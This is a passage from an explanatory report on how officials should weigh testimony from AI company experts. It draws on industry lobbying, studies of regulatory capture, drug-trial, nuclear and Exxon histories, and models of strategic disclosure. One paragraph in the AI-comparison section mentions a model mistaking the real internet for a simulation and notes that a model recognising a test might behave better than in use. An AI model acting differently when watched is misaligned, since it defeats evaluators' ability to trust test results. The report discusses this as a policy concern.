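The table covers only each person's incentives, and some people resist theirs. The incentives also depend on the details of the bill. For example, if small companies could not afford the tests, the chief executive of a large one would have another reason to support the bill. Critics often accuse the labs of having this motive.

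### Political spending

Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts their contributions ahead of the November 2026 US midterms at more than $180 million. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

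*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the spending of two opposing political networks, both with backers at AI companies. OpenAI's president and investors financed Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Public First, which says it supports tighter regulation, was set up a few months later to counter it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York.

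Officials can check a company's testimony against such gifts. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. If an OpenAI witness tells a state legislature that the company welcomes regulation, members can ask which state laws it would accept. They should ask an executive, since a researcher has no control over Brockman's donations.

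Heavy political spending does not guarantee results. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, and their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, also lost (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But a week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so those results are a poor test of what the rest of the money achieved. Some legislators may also have dropped a bill for fear of becoming the next target, and election results would not show that.

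### Three studies of industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews about company influence with 17 experts on US AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence through academics, and nine named information management, in which companies withhold information, release it selectively or use it to mislead officials.

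People who work in policy can notice things that leave no public record, such as what a company chooses to mention in a private meeting. Fifteen of the 17 interviewees raised agenda-setting, but that does not show how often it happens or whether it works. None of them was there to speak for industry, and a different 17 might have stressed different things. The interviews show how regulatory capture could happen, but they do not trace any particular rule to a particular company's influence.

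*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list is very broad. It includes lobbying and bribery, but also hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, both of which can be wrong without changing any policy.

The choice of articles strongly affected how often a mechanism appeared. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first 25 articles, which came from a pool researchers had picked themselves, but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters coverage around major AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure the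 extent of capture. Officials can use their study as a catalogue of reported tactics to look for, though successful private lobbying may never reach the news.

### Does industry flood regulators with evidence?

The third study looks for the form of information capture that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described, in which companies sway regulators through the volume of information they submit. If AI companies were doing this in public consultations, their comments should be full of evidence.

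For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 comments from 40 US federal dockets, the public files where agencies gather responses to proposed rules or requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

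This is evidence against the simplest version of information capture, in which businesses overwhelm an agency with research, but it does not rule out other versions. Controlling for comment length leaves out part of what Wagner was worried about, since a company can overwhelm an agency by writing more. Even so, the raw numbers show little sign of businesses overwhelming agencies with research. The 709 business comments, the largest group, cited only 748 research works in total, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups.

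A bigger limitation is that a lab's most valuable evidence is unpublished. Nobody can cite the results of a secret evaluation, and a company that kept them from the regulator would look in these data like a company with little to say. The nine experts who told Wei and colleagues about information management were describing this kind of control over evidence. Public comments also exclude private briefings, such as Anthropic's on Mythos Preview. The business category covers companies of every kind, and frontier labs can be only a small part of it. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so some companies may leave the formal argument to them.

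Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Agencies' citations to the comments would not settle the question either. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. To find out whether a lab influenced a rule, a researcher would need the successive drafts, a record of what the lab told officials in public and in private, and some idea of what the officials would have written without the lab's input. Agencies can make that possible by keeping the drafts and writing down what companies tell them in meetings.

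## The record of industry scientists in medicines, nuclear power and fossil fuels

Officials have often depended on experts with a stake in the outcome. In medicines, nuclear power and fossil fuels, enough internal files have become public that outsiders can compare what the experts knew with what officials and the public heard.

### Drug trials run by the manufacturer

US law requires a manufacturer to prove that a new drug works before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not afford to test every candidate itself, so it judges trials that the company designs, pays for and runs. The company must tell the agency about its trials before they begin and report all the results, including failures. FDA statisticians can redo the analysis using individual patients' data, and inspectors can visit clinics to check the company's figures against medical records.

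Medical journals had no such powers, so doctors could see more favourable results than the regulator did. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues measured the difference for 12 antidepressants by comparing the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with more than 12,000 patients, with the matching journal articles. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises their findings. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if the drug had worked, and only three were recognisably disappointing to a reader. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

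Unpublished trials explain only part of why antidepressants look more effective in journals than in the FDA's records. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, every fluoxetine trial in the set was published, yet the drug's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data. For nefazodone it was 41% smaller. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which also covers newer drugs, counts ten negative trials that journal articles presented as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or replacing the main outcome with a secondary one. No one can detect such a replacement without the plan the company filed before the trial.

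Public registration requirements for trials began in 2005, and a 2007 law made companies report results publicly. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published accurately. So were seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 on a standard scale and the newer drugs' effect by 0.05. The newer drugs' true effect on that scale was 0.24.

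The new rules probably helped, but this comparison can't prove it, because the newer trials were also about three times as large and covered only four drugs. A company could still leave most of a drug's trials unpublished. The FDA saw seven trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, and five were negative, but only the two positive trials appeared in journals. Turner and colleagues list public registry numbers only for those two.

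The pattern extends well beyond antidepressants. In 2012, Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 48 studies that compared industry-funded research with other research. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* gives the main result as a relative risk of 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured the treatment, about 66 out of 100 industry-funded ones would. Cochrane's 2017 update drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and reached the same or similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

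Some of this difference could be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for trials only of drugs it expects to succeed. The difference also doesn't appear everywhere, since only five of 11 studies of surgical research found a link between sponsorship and positive results. But the 2012 review found that industry-funded trials were no worse on the usual checks for bias, and that one possible explanation for the difference was conclusions that went beyond the data. An official who asks only whether a company ran its tests competently would miss overstated conclusions of this kind.

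### User fees

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and the agency has promised in return to finish most reviews by a deadline. Congress introduced the fees after years of complaints, including from AIDS patients, that reviews were too slow. Reviews sped up, and the fees now cover most of their cost.

A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not directly reward approval. Critics worry more about the deadlines, and about the agency having to renegotiate the terms with the industry every five years. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis.

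Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body would have industry funding and a review deadline. It would need a way to suspend the deadline when a test produced a result its staff did not understand.

### A nuclear regulator that promoted nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from it, while the agency continued to make nuclear weapons. According to the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, these duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency.

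In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners voted three to one to issue a conditional construction permit anyway. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would be at the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and it offered a copy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, only if the committee kept it confidential.

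The experts were more candid than the AEC. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful anyone tried to be. But the experts lacked experience with the reactors they were about to build. By the late 1960s manufacturers were designing reactors of up to about 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had operated one much larger than 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its caseload grew by about 600%.

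Engineers were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold if the reactor lost its cooling water and its fuel melted. They could not promise that for a large reactor, so protecting the public now depended on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core after a pipe broke.

In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test site in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the emergency coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The result showed that the methods engineers used to predict such an accident were unreliable, although the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show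 that real systems would fail.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to back a new type of reactor. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

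The AEC then agreed to public hearings, which it hoped would settle the technical questions. They began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Critics could cross-examine experts from the AEC and the manufacturers, which put the laboratory scientists' doubts on the record. The AEC issued new requirements in December 1973. The following year Congress abolished the agency and gave its regulatory role to the NRC.

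The engineers' confidence in emergency cooling proved largely justified. From late 1978 researchers ran larger tests in Idaho with a real nuclear core, and the cooling worked better than their calculations had predicted. The AEC had damaged its credibility by hiding a problem that its engineers could probably have explained.

Insiders who raised the alarm were not always right either. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that if everyone in the US received the permitted dose of radiation, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, their jobs gave the claim special credibility. But no one expected the whole country to receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence, and most radiation experts thought they had greatly exaggerated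 the risk. The AEC still proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Most plants' releases were already far below the old limits, so the change probably cost the industry little.

### The General Electric engineers and the reactor safety study

In February 1976 three middle managers at General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose resigned together. Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh had spent most of their careers working on nuclear plants. Time's *The San Jose Three* reports that they left to campaign for a California ballot measure that would restrict new reactors. In his resignation letter, Minor called nuclear reactors and weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

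They testified to the Joint Committee on 18 February, together with an engineer who had just resigned from the NRC. Ralph Nader, a prominent opponent of the industry, had pointed out in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that the invitation came from the committee's chairman, John Pastore, who had championed nuclear power for two decades.

The engineers had given up good salaries, which suggests that they were sincere but is weaker evidence that they were right. Their work qualified them to judge some of their claims better than others. Bridenbaugh had worked on the Mark I containment, a General Electric design that he thought might not withstand a severe accident. In 2011 containments of that design failed at Fukushima in Japan. Expertise in containment buildings did not qualify the engineers to make claims about the future of all life. California's voters rejected the ballot measure in June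 1976 by about two to one.

Congress had a very different assessment available at the time. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had commissioned a study of how likely a serious accident was, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC describes it as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. In such an assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They then estimate how often each safety system would fail to respond, multiply the figures along each chain of failures, and add up the results for all the chains.

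Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails one time in 100. Multiplying the two gives one accident in a million years. But if an earthquake can break the pipe and disable the cooling at the same time, the true rate could be many times higher. This estimate also leaves out any sequence of failures the analysts did not think of.

The study's summary, which far more people read than the technical volumes, rated a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania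 partly melted down.

That accident began with a small leak that the operators misread. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while regulators focused on large pipe breaks. Its ranking of dangers would have been more useful to officials than its comparison of reactor accidents with meteorite strikes.

### Exxon's forecasts and its advertisements

Exxon's scientists were warning the company's executives about global warming by 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the accuracy of the company's projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.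 Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures measured up to 2019, and counted it as accurate if any difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

By that test, ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Twelve were accurate after allowing for the gap between the greenhouse gas levels that the scientists assumed and those that occurred. The highest figure, 83%, comes from counting each graph or table once, even if it showed several scenarios. A vague projection passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and anything below zero is worse than predicting no warming. The 16 projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 earlier projections by academic and government scientists.

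The company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade on average, and the independent scientists expected 0.19°C. In reports from 1979 to 1985, the company's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

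Exxon's leaders described global warming very differently from the company's scientists. A company projection from 1982 implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet 1.3°C more than 450 would. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew the difference between the same two levels, because "the models simply are not that good".

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) sorted 187 documents by whether they accepted or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted it, compared with only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, 81% of which expressed doubt.

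The figure for internal documents depends on a judgement about which doubts to count. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts that were reasonable at the time, which mostly meant those expressed before the IPCC had reached its conclusions. If those doubts are counted, most of the internal documents that took a position both acknowledged warming and doubted it. Exxon's scientists in the early 1980s were less certain than readers might infer from the headline figure, and so were most other climate scientists.

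ExxonMobil objected that the researchers had looked at too few advertisements and had treated Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999, as one company. The second objection is partly valid, because Exxon did most of the research while Mobil ran most of the early advertisements. Supran and Oreskes responded in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) by searching 1,448 advertisements. Among advertisements from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, this larger search lowered the share expressing doubt from 81% to 72%. They also found that the company had kept publishing doubts after the merger.

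Mobil had also known about climate change. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 Mobil report that warned of coastal flooding and possible restrictions on fossil fuels. It adds that ExxonMobil's response relied on a critical review without disclosing that the company had paid for it. Supran and Oreskes have their own interests, since they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but the documents are public, so readers can check how the two coded them.

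Exxon's scientists published their climate research and contributed to IPCC reports, which is why Supran and Oreskes reject the common charge that the company suppressed it. But far fewer people were likely to read the papers than the advertisements. Half of the peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, while the advertisements ran in a newspaper with millions of readers and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. An internal letter from 1982 said the research gave Exxon the credentials to "speak with authority", and a 1988 memo set out a public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty". The company could then use its scientists' reputation with officials while telling the public to doubt their findings.

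### Biased research and withheld research

Research is biased when its design, analysis or reporting pushes the answer towards what the sponsor wants. A company can also keep the public from benefiting from sound research by withholding it or contradicting it in public. Officials need to know which problem they have, since a remedy for one may not fix the other.

| Industry | How good was the experts' work? | What did people outside hear? | What brought the truth out? |
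| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicines | The trials passed the usual checks, but favourable results were more likely to reach print | The FDA saw every trial; doctors saw about two-thirds of the older antidepressant trials, some with altered results | A legal duty to file everything, and researchers who compared the files with the journals |
| Nuclear power | Mostly sound engineering, with too much confidence in untested predictions | The AEC kept failed tests from Congress | Press reports, public hearings and an independent review |
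| Fossil fuels | Forecasts about as accurate as those of independent scientists | Advertisements and chief executives stressed doubt | Internal memos that journalists published in 2015 |

Repeating a biased study or reanalysing its data can expose the bias, but repeating Exxon's modelling would have achieved little, because academic scientists had already reached the same answer. In that case, officials needed the company's internal forecasts to compare with what its executives were saying.

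Withholding evidence can also create bias. Both published vilazodone trials may have been sound, but a doctor who read only those two would have had a badly distorted view of the drug. The doctor also needed to know that five other trials existed, which closer inspection of the published two would not have revealed. Trial registers are meant to provide that information.

The two problems also involve different people. In the antidepressant trials, whoever prepared the results for publication had to take part in distorting them. Exxon's scientists could do honest work, publish it and report it to their managers while the public affairs department paid for advertisements that said the opposite. A legislator who questioned one of those scientists in 1985 would probably have heard a fair account of the science.

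### How far AI resembles each case

AI testing today resembles drug trials before public registers existed. A frontier lab chooses which capability evaluations to run, how many attempts to give the model and which results to put in the system card. If it ran ten tests and reported seven, outsiders would have no way to tell. Governments could require labs to file their planned evaluations in advance, with the score on each that would count as dangerous, and then to report every result. This would take little work compared with running the tests.

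AI regulators also have an advantage over the FDA, because repeating an AI test is far cheaper than repeating a drug trial with hundreds of patients. Once the UK institute had built Zero Energy, a typical attack on it by either Astra model cost less than $500. But a developer can update a model a week after approval, whereas a pill stays the same. A pill also can't react to being tested. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and a model that recognised a test might behave better in it than in use.

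Governments that want to use AI as well as regulate it, as the White House did with Mythos Preview, have a double role partly like the AEC's. AI companies also extrapolate as reactor designers did, by building models more capable than any they have tested. But the AEC owned the laboratories that found the cooling problem, whereas AI companies own most of the equivalent evidence. Separating promotion from regulation, as Congress did in 1974, would not by itself give an AI regulator access to that evidence.

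AI also has no equivalent of the reactor engineer's list of pipes, pumps and valves. Even with such a list, the Reactor Safety Study understated the uncertainty in its estimates. When a lab's risk report estimates the probability of a catastrophe, officials should expect that estimate to be even more uncertain than the study's.

The comparison with Exxon is popular but fits less well, because AI companies often publicise the dangers of their products, which Exxon's advertisements did not do. Anthropic, for example, announced that Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking. Officials could also have checked Exxon's public claims against a large body of independent research, but no such research exists for a model that nobody outside the lab has used.

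A company can be open about one danger and quiet about another, though, or use different words for different audiences. Officials can use Supran and Oreskes's method and compare what a lab tells investors, legislators and the public about a risk with its internal documents on that risk. They may need legal powers to obtain those documents.

Governments can also score the forecasts, without waiting 40 years. In April 2026, Logan Graham predicted that rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. His prediction looked sound by 1 December, when the two Astra models had beaten a harder network than any that Mythos Preview was known to have beaten. One good forecast is not much of a record, but a government that wrote down every such prediction, with its date and author, would soon know which company scientists to listen to.

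## How far an interested expert's word should change your mind

Building a record of forecasts takes time, and officials often have to act sooner. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Unlike another expert, a novice has no opinion of their own on the subject worth relying on. An official is in the same position when one scientist calls a model safe and another calls it dangerous.

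Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Novices usually cannot tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but they can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. This comparison also requires an opponent who knows enough to object. If everyone who has used an unreleased model works for the company that made it, there may be no such opponent.

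Academic credentials remain useful evidence when an expert has an interest in the outcome, because a university that awarded a doctorate ten years ago had no stake in this year's model. But they only show general competence, and a competent scientist can still be wrong about a particular model. A senior job title at a lab reflects only the employer's judgment of the scientist. Agreement among experts adds little when they all work from the same test results.

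To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies that non-profits funded but in only 5% of those that drug companies funded. A novice who knows nothing else about two experts should therefore prefer the one without a stake. If both own shares in the same company, the shares don't help the novice choose between them, but they still affect how far to believe either one. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win funding, because novices have little chance of noticing it.

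Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and they remain good evidence when experts share an employer. A novice can check them because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right, regardless of who employed the astronomer. Specific predictions are the most useful because they are hard to get right by luck. Warnings of disaster are harder to score. If a government acts on one and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong or the action may have worked.

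*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reach better justified judgements by assessing experts. But an official has some advantages over the novice imagined in these discussions, including the power to demand documents and pay for a separate test.

### Anderson's checks on honesty and accountability

Goldman's novice has to pick between two experts, while the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked when the public should accept what scientists say at all. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she looked for checks that anyone with a high-school education and web access could carry out. The checks cover a scientist's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism from others who know the subject, and she tried them on climate science.

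Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists who regularly publish in the field, to its recognised leaders at the top. This ranking suits climate science, where much of the evidence is public. It can mislead an official who asks about a frontier model, because it would place a prize-winning professor who has never used the model above the junior researcher who tested it. Anderson does count access to the evidence as part of expertise, so the official should ask about access separately.

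Conflicts of interest come first on her list of reasons to doubt someone's honesty. Nearly every company scientist has one, so knowing this does little to help a government tell which of them are less honest. Other items on the list are more useful for that, such as earlier scientific dishonesty, cherry-picked data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents' arguments.

Anderson also distrusts scientists who refuse without a good reason to share data or methods, or who take their ideas to the press or politicians before making their case to other experts. AI labs often publish on their own websites and brief governments first, so many company claims would do badly on this check. But withholding is sometimes justified, as with the cryptographic methods of December 2026.

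Another bad sign is repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows no palaeontology can see that the denier hasn't answered. An official can likewise check whether a lab has answered an outside evaluator's criticism or only restated its conclusion.

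Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the great majority of a diverse group of experts agree. This is sensible for a citizen forming an opinion, but an official who must allow or block a release next month has to decide how far the evidence justifies trusting the experts, and act on that.

### How much a warning should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement should change your mind. It is the probability that someone would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model poses a serious risk. A candid company would warn 90% of the time if the risk were real, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it were not. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 10, or 9.

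Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. The candid company would warn about 180 of those and 80 of the safe ones. So 180 of its 260 warnings would be correct, and hearing one should raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 69%.

A strategic company that wants strict rules might warn whether or not the risk is real. Its warnings would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not change the estimate. If the official thinks the company is equally likely to be candid or strategic, the chance of a warning is 95% when the risk is real (the average of 90% for a candid company and 100% for a strategic one) and 55% when it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7, so a warning raises the estimate to about 30%.

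An assurance of safety counts for much more here, because only a candid company would give one. It would do so 10% of the time if the risk were real and 90% of the time if it were not. The official's estimate of the risk falls to about 3%, whether the official was sure beforehand that the company was candid or thought it only 50% likely.

If the strategic company instead wants to sell its model quickly and always says it is safe, only a candid company would warn. A warning therefore raises the estimate to 69% despite the doubts about the company, while an assurance lowers it only to about 13%.

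| What the official believes about the company | Chance of serious risk after a warning | Chance of serious risk after an assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly candid | 69% | 3% |
| Equally likely to be candid or to warn whatever the facts | 30% | 3% |
| Equally likely to be candid or to reassure whatever the facts | 69% | 13% |
| 50% candid, 25% sure to warn, 25% sure to reassure | 37% | 10% |

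Even slight suspicion has a large effect. If the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would warn regardless, its warning raises the estimate from 20% to 54% instead of 69%. But suspicion never justifies believing the opposite of what the company says, because even a warning from a company that always warns leaves the estimate at 20%.

The starting estimate also matters. An official who began at 5% would reach only 32% after a warning, even if they were certain the company was candid. Two officials who trust a company equally can therefore still disagree about what to do after hearing from it. They would settle the disagreement faster by discussing why they started at 5% or 20% than by arguing about the company's motives.

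### What economic models add

A company may adapt what it says to how it expects officials to react. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision maker and can say anything without penalty. Both know how their interests differ. The adviser's messages in effect give only a range that contains the truth, but they can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

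Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the company always wants the official to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. The company cannot credibly report an exact number. If the official took the number at face value, the company would add 10, and if the official subtracted 10, the company would add 20. But it can credibly say "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above. The official would treat "low" as 15 and "high" as 65, the middle of each range. At a true level of 30, the company would want the official to act on 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it gains nothing by giving the wrong answer. If the company wanted to add only two points, it could credibly report up to five ranges. If it wanted to add 25 or more, the official would learn nothing from its report.

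According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants can reveal everything, while messages from an adviser with directly opposed interests carry no information. Most company scientists are between these extremes, since they too would suffer from a catastrophe but may accept more risk than the public would.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume instead that the parties provide evidence the decision maker can verify. A company can then hide a bad result but cannot invent a good one. If the official knows that every lab has run a certain safety test, the lab with the best score will publish it. The official will then assume any silent lab did worse, so the lab with the next-best score will publish too, and so on down to the worst.

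Milgrom and Roberts found that officials may not need to hear from competing parties if they know which facts matter, know what the company wants and are sceptical enough when it leaves something out. Without that knowledge and scepticism, hearing from competitors is not generally enough. Competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica explain the result, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. But two labs that both want to release models quickly may both prefer to hide a fact that would delay them.

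A company's silence is weaker evidence of serious risk if the official is not sure that the company ran the test. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the company publishes good results and hides bad ones. If the official is certain that it ran the test, silence means a bad result and raises the estimate of serious risk from 20% to 69%. If there is only a 60% chance that it ran the test, silence raises the estimate to 34%. This is another reason to make companies register their tests in advance.

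*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding a rival can make a company less open when disclosure harms the company. If disclosure would give away trade secrets, for example, a company with a fairly good result may keep quiet, even though the official will then think worse of it than it deserves. A rival gives the company even less reason to speak, because it expects the rival's evidence to correct some of that bad impression. The official can end up worse off with two companies than with one, even if the companies want opposite things.

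The effect reverses when companies are penalised for hiding evidence. A company then conceals a result only if silence makes the official think better of it than the facts justify. It expects a rival's evidence to move the official's view back towards the truth, so it gains less from concealment and discloses more. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. A government would do well to have a penalty of this kind in place before it invites rival labs to comment on each other's models.

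Evidence also costs money to gather, and each expert has less reason to pay for an investigation if others are likely to investigate. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that a decision maker may therefore prefer one biased expert to several.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that real testimony usually falls somewhere between talk that carries no penalty for lying and evidence that nobody can fake. A company scientist risks little by telling an official that a model seems well behaved. Saying that the model failed all 40 attempts at a named test is riskier, because records could prove the statement false. Officials should give more weight to statements that records could disprove.

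### When a biased adviser is the right one to ask

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision maker can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. The adviser in his model reduces complicated information to a simple recommendation. The decision maker knows which way the adviser leans, and the adviser does not adjust the recommendation to manipulate the decision.

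The figures in the table show why the direction of the bias matters. Suppose an official will block a model only if they put the chance of serious risk above 50%, and their estimate before any warning is 20%. If the company may be warning for its own benefit, its warning raises the estimate only to 30%, and the official still allows the model. If the company would rather reassure, its warning raises the estimate to 69%, which is enough to change the decision.

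A more cautious official, who blocks anything above 10%, plans to block the same model. The company that likes to reassure can't change this decision, since even its assurance leaves the estimate at 13%. An assurance from the company that likes to warn lowers the estimate to 3%, so the official can allow the release. In both cases, the useful adviser shares the official's leaning, because only that adviser's disagreement is surprising enough to change the decision.

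This only partly fits a company scientist. The scientist may well adjust the advice, and the official may not know which way the scientist leans on a particular bill.

### Statements against interest

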